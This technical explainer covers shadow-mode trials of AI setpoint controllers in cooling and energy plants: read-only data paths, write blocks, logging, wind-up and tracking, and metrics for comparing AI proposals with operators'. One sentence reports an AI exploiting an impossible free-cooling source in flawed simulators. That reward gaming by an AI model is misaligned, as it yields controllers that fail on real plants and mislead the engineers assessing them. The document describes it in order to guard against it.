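# Open-loop trials of AI controllers in energy systems: comparing AI setpoints with operators' before handing over control

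## What an open-loop trial is and where it comes in testing

An open-loop trial tests an AI controller on a working plant, which is the physical equipment being controlled, such as a boiler, a set of chillers, a heating network or part of a grid. The AI reads live measurements and calculates the settings it would use, but it cannot send them to the equipment. Operators continue to run the plant as usual. Engineers then compare the AI's settings with the operators' and decide whether the AI is ready for a more demanding test.

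In a plant that cools an office building, for example, chillers cool water and pumps send it to coils in the air ducts, where it picks up heat before flowing back. The operator keeps the water leaving the chillers at 7 °C. This target is a setpoint, a value that a lower-level controller receives and tries to maintain. At three o'clock on a hot afternoon, an AI with access to the same sensors calculates that 8 °C would use less electricity. The water stays at 7 °C, which the log records as the executed setpoint, the one in force. The log also records 8 °C as the proposed setpoint, the one the AI would have sent.

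Nobody can tell from the two setpoints alone whether the AI or the operator was right. A chiller runs more efficiently when it makes warmer water, but the coil then needs more water to do the same cooling. Pump power rises with about the cube of the flow, so 10% more water takes about a third more power. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando, 2026) used a simulated Brisbane office plant as a test case. The plant's chiller was roughly 3% more efficient for each degree the water was warmer, but above about 8 °C the pump reached full speed and the air could no longer stay cool enough. The best setpoint was about 7.75 °C at cooling loads below 250 kW and about 5.6 °C above 400 kW. In such a plant, the AI's 8 °C would be close to the best setpoint on a mild morning but well above it on a hot afternoon.

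An AI will not always set the water warmer, either. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) tested data-centre cooling strategies on a simulated copy of the plant. The AI that controlled the water temperature consistently chose colder water than the baseline, which made the chillers work harder but reduced the pumps' work. A one-degree gap can also look large on a chart but be worth almost nothing. When Zhao and colleagues searched for the best water temperature for each hour, the resulting settings used 0.18% less energy than a fixed 6.67 °C, a difference well within the error of their simulation.

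### The layers of plant control

In this example, a fast automatic loop repeatedly compares the measured water temperature with 7 °C and corrects the chiller's output, so the operator never adjusts a valve by hand. Most such loops are PID controllers, which respond to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Other layers of control sit above and beside them. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) gives typical update intervals for a processing plant: one second for the PID loops, one minute for the controller that coordinates them, one hour for the optimiser of a single unit and one day for the optimiser of the whole site. A cooling plant has fewer layers, but the arrangement is similar.

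| Layer | Its task in a cooling plant | Typical time step |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Stop a chiller before its water freezes | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Fast automatic loops | Move valves and adjust machines to hold each setpoint | About a second |
| Setpoints | Choose the water temperature and the number of chillers running | Minutes to an hour |
| Economic optimisation | Plan the use of chillers and storage against energy prices | Hours to days |

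Designers usually place the AI at the setpoint layer. The oldest reason is financial. Jacques Richalet's group, which in 1976 published the first account of model predictive control in use, argued that steadier control earns little by itself. As Qin and Badgwell retell the argument, the gain comes from moving the plant's setpoint closer to a limit without crossing it, which steadier control makes possible. There is also little reason to replace the fast loops. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou point out in *MPC* that a well-tuned fast loop rejects disturbances much better than a slower controller above it can, because it runs more often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that production systems outside energy also confine the learned part to a narrow decision and keep the surrounding controller.

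The usual advice is to keep AI out of protection altogether. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, excludes protection and primary frequency control, the automatic response that steadies a grid within seconds. Those functions need equipment that behaves the same way every time, so that engineers can test one unit and trust the rest. This argument applies most strongly to agents built on language models, whose behaviour depends on their inputs and memory. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a trained controller with fixed weights is easier to test.

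For a fixed controller, timing is the more general objection. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in six other countries say that AI may miss the strict deadlines of plant control. CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and adds that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

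Some projects use AI below the setpoint layer. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman et al., 2026) describes an AI for hotels that chooses the position of each chilled-water valve every five minutes. A trial of that system compares its valve positions with those chosen by the existing automatic loop, which someone tuned once, when the building opened.

Most of the controllers are of two kinds. One is model predictive control (MPC), which uses an explicit model of the plant. At each step, the controller uses the model to compute a series of future adjustments that should give the best result within the plant's limits. It sends only the first adjustment, then takes new measurements and recomputes the series. An engineer who doubts a proposal can look up what the model predicted.

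Reinforcement learning learns from experience instead. The program takes an action, observes the state that follows and receives a reward, which in a cooling plant might be a score for comfort and energy use. Over many repetitions it learns a policy, a rule that turns measurements into actions. The experience can come from a simulator, from real equipment, or entirely from a fixed record of past operation. This last kind, called offline learning, avoids letting an untrained program experiment on a chiller. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) identifies its main difficulty as distribution shift, meaning that the policy may reach combinations of state and action that the record hardly contains. For example, if the operators held a setpoint at 7 °C all last summer, the record contains very little data about how the plant behaves at 8 °C.

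### What "open loop" means here

In control theory, "open loop" describes a controller that works without feedback, such as a timer that runs the heating from six to eight whatever the room temperature. The AI in an open-loop trial does receive measurements, but its output isn't connected to the plant. The incumbent stays in control, so the readings at five past three come from a plant run at 7 °C rather than at the AI's 8 °C.

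Industrial papers also use "open loop" in two other ways. MPC specialists describe their method as solving a sequence of open-loop problems, because each plan sets out future moves without waiting for new measurements. In an open-loop plant test, engineers change the plant's inputs, often by hand, and record how it responds. This is nearly the reverse of an open-loop trial, because the test changes how the plant runs and no AI chooses the changes. If a vendor says a controller "has run open loop", the buyer should ask which of these meanings the vendor intends.

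An open-loop trial normally runs in shadow mode, which means the computer logs the AI's proposals without showing them to the operators on duty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) calls this arrangement passive, since the new policy only records what it would have done while the existing controller still acts. Hiding the proposals protects the comparison, because an operator who keeps seeing 8 °C on a screen may start choosing setpoints closer to it, and the trial would then partly compare the AI with itself.

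In advisory mode, the operators see the AI's proposals and may apply them by hand, so the AI affects the plant only through a person, who closes the loop. In closed loop, the AI's setpoints go to the plant automatically, and the AI then sees their effects. The labels can be misleading, because Ali and colleagues call every output of their AI an "advisory" although the system has run only in shadow mode and nobody applies the outputs.

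Advisory mode suits slow decisions. Zhang and colleagues say its natural pace is hours to days, and they think a fifteen-minute dispatch cycle is already too fast for a person to digest each proposal and act on it. The hotel system has 104 units in shadow mode. One proposal per unit every five minutes comes to nearly 30,000 a day, more than any shift of operators could judge one at a time. For a controller like that, advisory mode is a realistic step only if someone first reduces the proposals to a few.

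### The order of tests

Bista sets out six steps for putting a learned controller into service. The textbook's running example is a communications network, but the steps carry over to an energy plant:

1. Evaluation on historical data shows cheaply whether the AI makes sensible choices in situations it did not train on.
2. Stress tests in a simulator add consequences, and they let engineers stage failures that nobody would provoke on a real plant.
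3. Replay in a digital twin, a plant model that follows one particular plant, adds that plant's own history of loads, weather and faults.
4. Shadow mode adds live data, with all the gaps and surprises that a tidy historical file leaves out.
5. Limited live use adds the first real effects of the AI's actions, on a small part of the plant and behind guardrails.
6. Full use adds scale and duration, and Bista allows it only after the team has tested its monitoring and its way back to the old controller.

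The tests run from cheap and harmless to expensive and consequential, and each early one can give misleading results in a known way. Scores on historical data are unreliable when the data doesn't cover the states a policy would visit. In a pricing simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, scores from data with such gaps ranked the candidate policies incorrectly. Simulators have errors that a learning program will find. Zhao and colleagues report that whenever their plant models contained a physically impossible source of free cooling, the AI quickly discovered and exploited it.

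Shadow mode catches a different class of mistake, as the hotel trial that began on 19 September 2026 shows. The historical file had recorded the fans of the small room units as always running, but in the live data they were off in 23% of the cycles. The AI had not trained on this type of unit, and its output for them swung between extremes instead of settling. The energy meter also needed repair, so Ali and colleagues could not yet draw any conclusions about energy. Each of these problems would have caused trouble in the first week of live control, and a shadow run is meant to find them before then.

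The same study is unusually careful about what each stage can establish. A simulator result describes only the simulator, a score on historical data describes how the AI relates to that data, and a shadow run describes the AI's proposals. Only a live pilot provides evidence about outcomes, and a claim of savings also requires comparing the building's energy use with what it would have been without the AI. Ali and colleagues conclude from a sixty-day replay that their controller is fit to take control, but that only a live pilot can show whether it does better than the existing one.

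Other sequences add physical testing before any work on the real site. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres built around a simulation of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system, proposes moving from simulation to a small physical testbed, then to shadow mode, then to supervised control of a non-critical part of the facility. It does not report a deployment. CISA similarly advises starting on dedicated test infrastructure, then moving to realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then going into production. A testbed can show that the controller and the equipment communicate properly and on time, but a shadow run is still needed to show how a particular building behaves in hot weather.

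### Where the practice comes from

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations put optimisers above their fast control loops long before anyone tried a neural network on a chiller. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version of model predictive control (MPC) in 1973. A few years later, Richalet's group described applications that included a refinery column and a power plant's steam generator. Darby and colleagues report that MPC in these industries typically runs every 30 seconds to two minutes and sends setpoints to the PID loops below it.

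Some plants added real-time optimisation above MPC. This software uses a detailed model of the plant in steady operation to find the most profitable operating point. It spread slowly, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Real-time optimization for refining*, an undated article from the technology's early years, counted about 100 large refinery applications, compared with 5,000 of advanced process control, the layer such optimisers were usually built on.

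Much of this optimisation reached the plant through people. Refiners often ran the software offline to study a new feed or a change of equipment. Darby and colleagues write that targets from planning and scheduling typically go to the operator "in an open-loop fashion", which means that the operator decides what to enter. This is advisory mode, and its value depends on how much of the advice operators apply. A plant with a real-time optimiser can pass some of the targets directly to the MPC layer.

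Shadow running has a smaller place in this history than one might expect, and the typical MPC project described by Darby and colleagues does not include it between simulation and switching the controller on. That project has four phases: a pretest, a plant test, modelling and simulation, and commissioning, in which engineers switch the controller on, watch it and tune it, usually over two to three weeks. The plant test probably explains why there is no shadow run. Engineers deliberately move every input that the controller may later use and record how the plant responds, then build the model from those records. The test and the model-building together often take more than half of the project's time. The model is therefore based on measured responses to known moves before engineers switch the controller on.

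An AI trained on ordinary operating records has had no such test. Months in shadow mode will show how it responds to live data, but nobody changes setpoints as a test during that time, and the water in the example stays at 7 °C.

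## Connecting the AI to live data without letting it act

In an open-loop trial, the plant might keep its water at 7 °C while the AI proposes 8 °C. The AI must have read-only access to plant data. Only a separate program may write to the plant, and at least two independent blocks must stop that program from passing on the AI's setpoints. All records must use the same clock, and a log must hold every input, proposal, limit and executed setpoint. Most of this is ordinary plant networking, but a few choices that look minor can decide the result of the comparison, such as which past setpoint the AI receives as an input.

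### The data path and the program that writes

CISA prefers designs in which the plant network pushes data out and the AI has no persistent inbound access. Where readings must cross into an office network, it recommends one-way transfer through an audited buffer. If hardware makes the link one-way, no software error on the AI's side can operate a valve. However, closed-loop control will need a return path, which a trial over a one-way link does not test.

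Many AI controllers have to run outside the control network. In 2025 CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was preparing a predictive controller for a plant that chills water for its largest accelerator. Monteiro, Bunijevac and colleagues explain in *Energy-Optimal Predictive Controller for Chiller-Based Cooling Plants of Accelerator Facilities* that the predictive controller cannot run on the plant's programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the existing rules. It also needs weather forecasts from the internet, which CERN's security policy bars from the equipment network. The team therefore put the predictive controller on a separate layer and left the existing rules in the PLC as the fallback if the predictive controller stops or the link fails.

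If the AI has its own connection to the plant, every new version of the AI is a new chance to write by accident. A separate program avoids this. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, describe one for language-model agents that adjust setpoints on a Korean test plant for very dry air. Every command passes through the same code, which checks in order whether:

1. the run's list of allowed points includes this one;
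2. the value is within the permitted range;
3. a person has recently written to the plant;
4. the change respects limits on step size, hourly and cumulative change, and waiting time.

The program then writes the value if the command is accepted, reads it back, and records every command, including those it refuses. An open-loop trial could use the same program with an empty list of allowed points, so that it refuses every command. The only change needed would be to run all four checks and record each result, because a refusal at the first check otherwise hides the results of the other three.

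### Two blocks on writing

Two blocks on writing to the plant are independent if no single mistake can disable both. A read-only account on the plant's side and a switch in the program that writes setpoints are independent, but two settings in the same configuration file are not. Before the trial, engineers should disable each block in turn and try to write to a spare point that controls nothing, to confirm that the other block stops the write by itself.

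During the trial, engineers should also check the plant's own records for writes by the AI, of which there should be none. CISA advises giving the AI an identity in the logs that is distinct from those of people and other machines, so engineers can search under that name.

### The clock and the log

Each row of the log needs to record when the readings were taken, when the AI proposed a setpoint, and when the executed setpoint changed, if it did. Suppose the AI proposes 8 °C at 15:00 and the operator raises the setpoint to 8 °C at 15:02. If the log stamps both at 15:05, it doesn't show which came first, so readers can't rule out that the AI copied the operator's new setpoint from its input data.

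A useful row for the example might contain the following.

| Entry | Example | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the readings | 15:00:00 | Fixes which information the AI had |
| Inputs as received, with quality flags | Outdoor air 33 °C, one flow reading missing | Lets engineers recompute the proposal |
| AI version | Version 12 | Ties the result to one program |
| Raw output | 8.4 °C | Shows what the AI calculated before any limit |
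| Limit applied | At most 1 °C per change | Explains the gap between output and proposal |
| Proposed setpoint | 8.0 °C | The value the AI would have sent |
| Executed setpoint and who set it | 7.0 °C, operator | The other half of the comparison |
| State of the plant | Two chillers running, one under repair | Separates the operator's choices from constraints |

The executed setpoint should be read from the plant's controller. At Joo and Kim's plant, operators can change setpoints through the supervisory software or a web page. In one recorded incident, a sweep of setpoint changes came from outside the agent's server, so a list of the commands that had passed through that server would have missed them all.

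Data cleaning can also damage the log. The hotel trial had data at both one-minute and five-minute intervals, and Ali and colleagues found that routine removal of duplicate rows discarded half the usable data. In testing, they also found an error that credited the AI with a result one step too early.

### Freezing the AI or letting it learn

A trial's result applies only to the version tested, so the simplest trial uses one frozen version throughout. It also switches off any random exploration left over from training, as Bista's sample code for shadow mode does. Tuning the controller creates a new version. Monteiro and colleagues planned to fine-tune the CERN chiller controller during a shadow run of a couple of months. That is a sensible use of the time, but the final version then needs its own trial period without changes before it can pass.

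An AI that keeps learning during a trial is harder to evaluate. The newer of the hotel project's two agents trains at 2 a.m. each night for up to 10,000 steps, and the new version can replace the old one by morning. A four-week trial might therefore cover 28 versions with one day of evidence for each, which tests the learning procedure more than any particular controller. The new records also contain only the incumbent's commands, so the nightly training adds no direct evidence about how the AI's own proposals would perform.

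A reasonable compromise is to score a frozen version while a copy learns alongside it. Either way, every row of the log must identify the version. Ali and colleagues make this easier by never reusing a version label and by having the running service report which version it has loaded.

### Keeping the proposals out of sight

Shadow mode normally hides the AI's proposals from operators so that they don't shift their own setpoints towards the AI's. If an operator sees the AI propose 8 °C for a week and moves from 7 °C to 7.5 °C, the gap halves, but nobody can tell from the log whether the operator learned something useful or just gave in, so the effect can't be corrected for afterwards. An operator who distrusts the AI may instead avoid its values, which widens the gap.

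There are still good reasons to show operators the proposals. Monteiro and colleagues wanted the shadow run to help train them, and their control panel displays each requested setpoint beside the active one. The contamination is probably small there, because the chillers' water temperature either stays constant all year or is changed by operators once or twice a year, and fixed rules determine how many chillers run. In a plant where operators adjust the setpoint every few hours, it would be safer to hide the proposals until the scored period ends, then use the recorded ones for training. Anyone who has to see them live, such as an engineer watching for faults, should not be choosing setpoints.

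### Wind-up and the previous setpoint

Many controllers add up past error. If the air in a building stays too warm, the controller lowers its setpoint for the water temperature slightly at each step until the air reaches its target. This works as long as the building uses these setpoints. In an open-loop trial it doesn't, so the error persists and the setpoint keeps falling, which engineers call wind-up.

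For example, a controller might start by proposing a water temperature of 7 °C and lower its proposal by 0.1 °C every five minutes for each degree that the air is above target. If the operator holds the water at 7 °C and the air stays one degree too warm, the controller proposes 4.6 °C after two hours. When the air falls to half a degree below target in the evening, the proposal starts to rise by 0.05 °C every five minutes and takes four hours to get back to 7 °C. During those four hours, the controller proposes extra cooling for a building that is already too cold, and it would apply that cooling if given control.

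The remedy is called tracking. Engineers feed the executed setpoint back to the controller, which then corrects part of the difference at each step:

*next proposal = proposal − 0.1 × error + 0.5 × (executed setpoint − proposal)*

With the water at 7 °C and the air one degree above target, the proposed setpoint stays at 6.8 °C, where the two corrections balance. When the air falls to half a degree below target, the proposed setpoint rises above 7 °C within ten minutes and settles at 7.1 °C.

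MathWorks' *Switch Controller Online and Offline with Bumpless Transfer* shows the same effect in a simulation of MPC. An operator takes over for 90 time units and then returns control. When the controller receives the operator's signal throughout, the return is smooth. Without that signal, the controller's output climbs to the limit, and its estimate of the plant's condition becomes wrong because it is calculated as if the plant were receiving the controller's output. Returning control then causes a large jump.

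Tracking changes the meaning of the log. The 6.8 °C above is a small step in the preferred direction, its size set by the 0.5 that an engineer chose, and not the controller's estimate of the best water temperature. Standard industrial software can go further. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a PID block that recalculates the accumulated error so that the output follows the manual value. This makes the takeover smooth, but a trial that logged this output would record perfect agreement with the operator. MathWorks' example would produce the same false agreement, because it switches off the optimisation during manual operation and passes the operator's value to the output. A trial needs to keep the calculation running and log its result before any such correction.

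A learned policy may have no accumulated error, but it often receives the previous setpoint as an input. In closed loop, the AI's last proposal is also the last executed setpoint. In an open-loop trial the two can differ, for example when the AI proposes 8 °C but the operators set 7 °C. If the AI then receives 8 °C as the previous setpoint, it will treat the current readings as the plant's response to 8 °C water, although the setpoint was 7 °C. Any input that describes the state of the plant should therefore use the executed setpoint.

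This creates a risk for an AI trained to imitate operators. Operators leave most setpoints alone most of the time, so the AI can predict the next setpoint accurately by repeating the last one. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes this problem in self-driving cars. A policy that copies its previous action has low error on training and validation data, but in traffic it may keep driving towards a pedestrian because it was driving a moment ago. In an open-loop trial, a copying AI would match the operators almost perfectly. Once in control, it would receive its own last setpoint as input and might never change it. Engineers can test for copying by changing the previous setpoint in recorded inputs from 7 °C to 8 °C and recalculating the AI's proposals. If the new proposal is always 8 °C, whatever the load and weather, the AI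 is copying.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call these problems a persistent hazard of imitation learning. They studied robots whose human operators sometimes take over, and trained a small add-on to supply the difference between the person's action and the robot's overridden one. They prove that if the add-on also receives the overridden action, its task becomes equivalent to learning the person's whole action from scratch, so they advise leaving that input out. The log of an open-loop trial also pairs each executed setpoint with an overridden proposal, so the advice is relevant to anyone who plans to train a correction on that log.

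### CERN's four steps

An earlier CERN project shows where a live open-loop run can fit among other tests. The plant was a pair of air handling units, which heat, cool and circulate the air in one building. The existing PID loops held fixed setpoints. The new controller used MPC to choose damper openings, fan speed and coil settings that would keep the air within a range for the least energy. Schofield (2023), in *Virtual Commissioning for Advanced Control*, lists four steps before it went live:

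1. The team ran the controller's code against a detailed plant model, with no control hardware involved.
2. They added a PLC in the laboratory and tested its new logic and its communication with the controller.
3. They connected the controller to data from the working plant's PLC and ran it in open loop, with no commands going back.
4. They used live data to drive the plant model and let the controller run that model in closed loop under the day's actual conditions.

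Unlike in the third step, the controller's choices in the fourth affect what it reads next, although these effects are only as accurate as the model. The team also used the laboratory copy to test the operators' screens and the changes inside the PLC, where they had added a watchdog, which checks that the controller is still running, and a tracking value for smooth switching between MPC and PID.

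In mid-September 2023, CERN switched the controller on for one of the two units and left the other on its existing controls. The controller was running less than two hours after work began on site. Schofield, Ghawash and Blanco (2023) report in *Energy Consumption Optimisation using Advanced Control Algorithms* that that unit's coil and fan then used 1,159 kWh in about two weeks, compared with 3,998 kWh in the two weeks before.

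That drop of about 70% is not a reliable measure of the savings, because the weather had cooled and the two units affect each other. The second unit would have made a natural comparison, but it had a damper fault. Combined consumption fell by about 35%. Simulations on past data had predicted savings of 11% to 24% depending on the season, and the team concluded only that at least 20% seemed achievable. The quick start is better evidence for the four steps than the energy figures, because it suggests that few communication or logic problems were left to find on site. Neither talk gives a duration or a pass mark for the open-loop step, so that step's contribution is hard to judge.

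The laboratory copy stayed in use after the switch. The team tests every change to the controller there before trying it in the building.

### The hotel trial

Ali and colleagues give a much fuller account of a shadow run. Their frozen reinforcement learning agent serves all 104 hotel units from one small Nvidia computer on the site. A program called the policy runtime keeps the clock and is the only one that communicates with the building management system, the software that runs the hotel's equipment. Every five minutes it goes through the same cycle:

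1. The runtime collects the readings for a group of units, together with the weather.
2. It sends them to a forecaster, a small neural network that predicts each unit's temperature at the next cycle. For now the runtime only logs this forecast, and the agent doesn't use it.
3. It sends the readings to the agent, which calculates a valve position between 0% and 100% for each unit.
4. Fixed rules limit the position. It may differ from the last executed command by at most 10 percentage points, and further rules suppress tiny or very frequent changes.
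5. The runtime logs the result. It would write the position to the building only if a registry listed that unit as live.

The exchange between runtime and agent takes 172 to 188 milliseconds for 95 units, and the neural network accounts for only about 6 milliseconds of that. With five minutes available, delay is not a concern. The computer saves each unit's state at every cycle, so a crash does not lose or duplicate records. A third component estimates how much energy the hotel would have used under its old controls, but the estimate will matter only once the AI acts.

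The agent's service also keeps its own label for each unit, shadow or active, and can automatically promote a unit when certain thresholds are met, which is a good reason not to rely on the label alone to block writes. The registry is separate, and Ali and colleagues report that they verified two independent read-only gates and found no writes to the building from the agent.

The tests found a fault in the labels. At one point, 78 of the 104 units were labelled active although the service was sending them no commands. This was harmless to the hotel, but anyone reading the status screen would have concluded that the AI was controlling three quarters of the units. The opposite fault, in which a unit is labelled as shadow while the service sends it commands, would be dangerous. Only checking the commands themselves can rule out either fault.

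The 10-point limit can make the log misleading. It is measured from the last executed command, whoever issued it, which is the right choice for safety. Suppose the valve is at 40% and the agent calculates 90%. In closed loop, the valve could reach 90% in five steps. In shadow mode, the valve stays at 40%, so the limited proposal is 50% every time. The log would then show a gap of 10 points when the agent's raw output is 50 points from the valve's position, so the raw output belongs in the log too.

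The hotel trial compares the agent with an automatic loop rather than with people, so the loop's valve positions contain no human judgement about, say, a conference that starts at four. The agent's inputs also include the valve's position, its recent commands and what Ali and colleagues call a "PID hint", so some of its agreement with the loop may come from information about the loop. However, the loop can't be influenced by what is on a screen, so the trial avoids the problem of visibility.

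### What to write down before the trial starts

Once the log starts to fill, it is easy to find a measure on which the AI looks good. Writing the questions, duration and criteria in a dated document beforehand guards against this. Ali and colleagues use software to do this. A script checks each experiment's configuration before training, then runs the evaluations in a fixed order. They say this practice led them to recognise that an earlier simulator was defective, when they might otherwise have kept adjusting the AI to suit it. Joo and Kim registered three hypotheses before their evaluation and labelled every other comparison as exploratory, including some they added later. A trial report can separate registered hypotheses from exploratory comparisons in the same way.

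The trial's questions must be answerable from the log. For example, does the AI produce a valid setpoint in every cycle, including when a sensor fails? Can an engineer explain each case in which the AI differed from the operator by more than 1 °C for an hour? Engineers can't use the log to determine whether the AI will save 10%, because none of its setpoints reach the plant.

A shadow run's length is better defined by the operating conditions it must cover than by calendar dates. The CERN chiller project planned to connect its controller by the end of September 2025 and commission it by the end of December, so the shadow run would fall in autumn and miss the summer peak. A plan for a cooling plant might require at least ten days above 30 °C, five chiller starts and one planned outage, with a latest end date in case there are too few hot days. It should also state which days don't count, such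 as those after a change of AI version or during a long sensor failure.

For the hotel's newer agent, Ali and colleagues set five criteria for the first four weeks, including that fewer than 10% of its outputs be at the extremes and that the error log be empty. These two are easy to check and hard to dispute. A plan also needs a third result besides pass and fail, for questions the data can't answer, as happened with energy use when the hotel's meter needed repair, and it should name a decision-maker who did not build the AI.

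## Comparing the AI's setpoints with the operators'

The comparison starts with the gap between the proposed and the executed setpoint in each row of the log. If the AI proposes 8 °C and the operators hold 7 °C, the gap is +1 °C. Engineers can summarise a month of these gaps in an afternoon, but the summary is easy to misread because even a useless rule can match the operators nearly all day.

### Measures of the gap

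Let *p* be the proposed setpoint, *e* the executed one, *d* = *p* − *e* the gap, and *g* = |*d*| its absolute value. Engineers can calculate the following for a trial with *n* samples.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Median difference | The value of *g* that half the samples do not exceed |
| 90th-percentile difference | The value of *g* that 90% of samples do not exceed |
| Share within tolerance *b* | (samples with *g* ≤ *b*) / *n* |
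| Share at a limit | (samples with *p* at its minimum or maximum) / *n* |
| Lead or lag | The shift *k* that gives the highest correlation between Δ*p*(*t*) and Δ*e*(*t* + *k*) |
| Share in the right direction | (samples with *g* ≥ *h* where *d* points the right way) / (samples with *g* ≥ *h*) |

Suppose ten hourly gaps have sizes of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 °C. The median is 0.25 °C, the 90th percentile is 1.0 °C, and 80% of the samples are within 0.5 °C. The median alone would hide the two largest gaps, which engineers most need to look at. It also ignores the sign, so it needs a plot of *d* against load and time of day beside it. The plot would reveal, for example, that an AI's setpoints are half a degree warmer than the operators' by day and half a degree colder by night, even though the signed gaps average zero.

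The team should base the tolerance on how the plant responds, for example on the largest change in water temperature that makes no measurable difference to power or comfort. It has to set the tolerance before the trial, because any AI's setpoints would count as matching the operators' if the tolerance were wide enough.

If a large share of the AI's setpoints are at a limit, the AI is often switching between the minimum and maximum. Those setpoints can also be correct, since the coldest permitted water may be the right choice on the hottest afternoon of the year. Calculating the share separately for different load levels usually distinguishes these cases. Engineers should calculate it both from the AI's raw output and from the setpoints after limits are applied.

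Lead or lag describes whether the AI proposes changes before or after the operators make them. Δ*p* and Δ*e* are changes from one sample to the next, so with five-minute samples a best shift of three means that the AI tends to propose a change 15 minutes before the operators make it. If operators make only a few changes a day, listing the delay for each one is clearer. An AI that follows every change by exactly one sample is probably copying the executed setpoint from its inputs. An AI that leads may have responded sooner to a rising load, or it may change its proposal so often that one of the changes always comes first. Counting the AI's changes that no operator made will distinguish between these two explanations.

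### Which direction is right

To score direction, an evaluator has to decide which direction is physically right in each sample, which depends on the plant and its load. In the simulated Brisbane plant, where the best water temperature falls as the load rises, a 7 °C setpoint should be raised at 200 kW and lowered at 420 kW. An evaluator who assumed that warmer water always saves energy would wrongly mark the AI down for proposing colder water at 420 kW. Zhao and colleagues advise checking the benefit of warmer water for each plant instead of assuming it.

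A proposal can also change the setpoint in the right direction but by too much. At 200 kW, the best value is about 7.75 °C, so a proposal of 8.5 °C is as far off as the operators' 7 °C, yet it counts as correct.

The log is a poor guide to direction because the plant was already under control when the data were recorded. In the hotel, valves tend to be open when rooms are hot because the existing control loop opens a valve when its room gets hot. Ali and colleagues first trained their agent on a simulator that looked up similar moments in the hotel's records. For some units, the simulator reproduced this association instead of the cooling effect of opening the valve. The right direction therefore has to come from physics or deliberate tests. Where neither can establish the direction, engineers should exclude the sample and report how many they excluded.

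### Four measures that need no plant model

Ali and colleagues score each nightly version of their newer hotel agent on four measures that need only recorded data. They use data from Sundays, which they keep out of training. This is a sound precaution, but a hotel's Sundays may not resemble its weekdays.

The first measure, behaviour distance, combines the median and 90th-percentile difference between the agent's valve position and the existing loop's, the share within 10 percentage points, and the share at the extremes. It is useful as a warning. In the sixty-day replay, a version trained without later corrections drifted 49 to 90 points from the existing loop on a 0-to-100 scale. But the measure can't distinguish an improvement from a mistake, and an agent can score perfectly by copying the existing loop.

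A small distance can mean little, as one of the project's own criteria shows. It requires the new version's median distance from the older, frozen agent, not from the hotel's existing loop, to be at most 5 points. The nightly training already penalises the new version for moving away from that agent, so meeting the criterion mostly shows that the penalty works.

Critic calibration tests the part of the agent called the critic, which predicts the total reward that will follow an action. Later rewards count for less, by 2% per five-minute step. The measure compares the critic's prediction for the existing loop's action with the return that the hotel's records show:

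*calibration error = average size of (predicted return − realised return)*

The check compares the critic's predictions with realised returns, using only rows followed by a long record. A similar comparison during training requires at least 194 further steps (about 16 hours), beyond which rewards carry only about 2% of the total weight. If the average error is above 5, the team discards every score that depends on the critic's values. In the replay, one form of training predicted about −2 where the realised return was about −30, an error of about 28, which would fail the check. A pass is limited evidence because the check covers only actions that the existing loop took, and the critic may still be badly wrong about the actions that the agent would take instead.

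The third measure, fitted Q evaluation, tries to estimate exactly that. It starts with a guess at the value *Q* of each action *a* in each state *s*, then repeatedly replaces the guess:

*new Q(s, a) = recorded reward + 0.98 × old Q(next state, the agent's action there)*

After many rounds, the result is an estimate of the return the agent would earn if it were in control. The last term is difficult to estimate because it can require extrapolation, for example when the agent would open a valve to 90% but the records contain only positions near 40%. Ali and colleagues treat the result as "directional only", so it may suggest which of two versions is better but not by how much.

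The fourth measure is the share of the agent's departures from the existing loop that are in the physically correct direction, counting only departures of at least 5 percentage points. Without this threshold, the score would also depend on behaviour distance, because an agent that stays close to the loop makes mostly tiny departures, whose direction may be little more than noise. The number of departures has to be reported with the share, since an agent with only three departures, all correct, also scores 100%.

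In the live shadow run, the older agent's valve position had a correlation of +0.55 with room temperature, so it tended to open valves further in warmer rooms. This makes a reversed sign unlikely across the hotel as a whole. The correlation isn't evidence that the agent is better than the existing loop, which also opens valves in warm rooms.

### The rule that repeats the last setpoint

A day of five-minute samples has 288 rows. Suppose the operators change the setpoint in six of them. A rule that always repeats the setpoint from five minutes earlier is wrong in those six rows and right in the other 282. It therefore agrees with the operators 98% of the time without using load or weather data, and does better than an AI with 97% agreement.

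Engineers can correct for this by counting how many of the rule's errors the AI avoids:

*skill = (AI's matches − rule's matches) / (n − rule's matches)*

An AI with 285 matches has a skill of 3/6, or 50%. One with 280 matches has a skill of −33%, although its raw agreement is still 97%.

Scoring the moments of change separately is more informative. For each of the six changes, engineers record whether the AI had already proposed a move in the same direction, how large that move was and how early it came. They use only proposals made before the operator acted, because afterwards the AI's inputs may include the new setpoint. The repeat rule scores zero out of six. Engineers then count how many of the AI's own changes the operators also made within, say, half an hour. Without this second count, an AI that proposes a new value every five minutes could appear to have anticipated all six changes.

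Some changes are routine, such as a lower setpoint every weekday at six in the morning. A second simple rule, which repeats the setpoint from the same time on the previous working day, will predict many of them. An AI that beats only the first rule may have learned little more than these routine changes.

Research on self-driving planners that copy past behaviour suggests a further test. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, cite an earlier finding that a simple network using the car's own state could outperform far more elaborate planners. They therefore keep the first second of a recorded drive but give the planner a new destination, so that continuing as before is no longer correct. An equivalent test for a cooling plant would keep several hours of recorded inputs, replace the load forecast with one for a much hotter day, and check whether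 the AI's proposed setpoints change.

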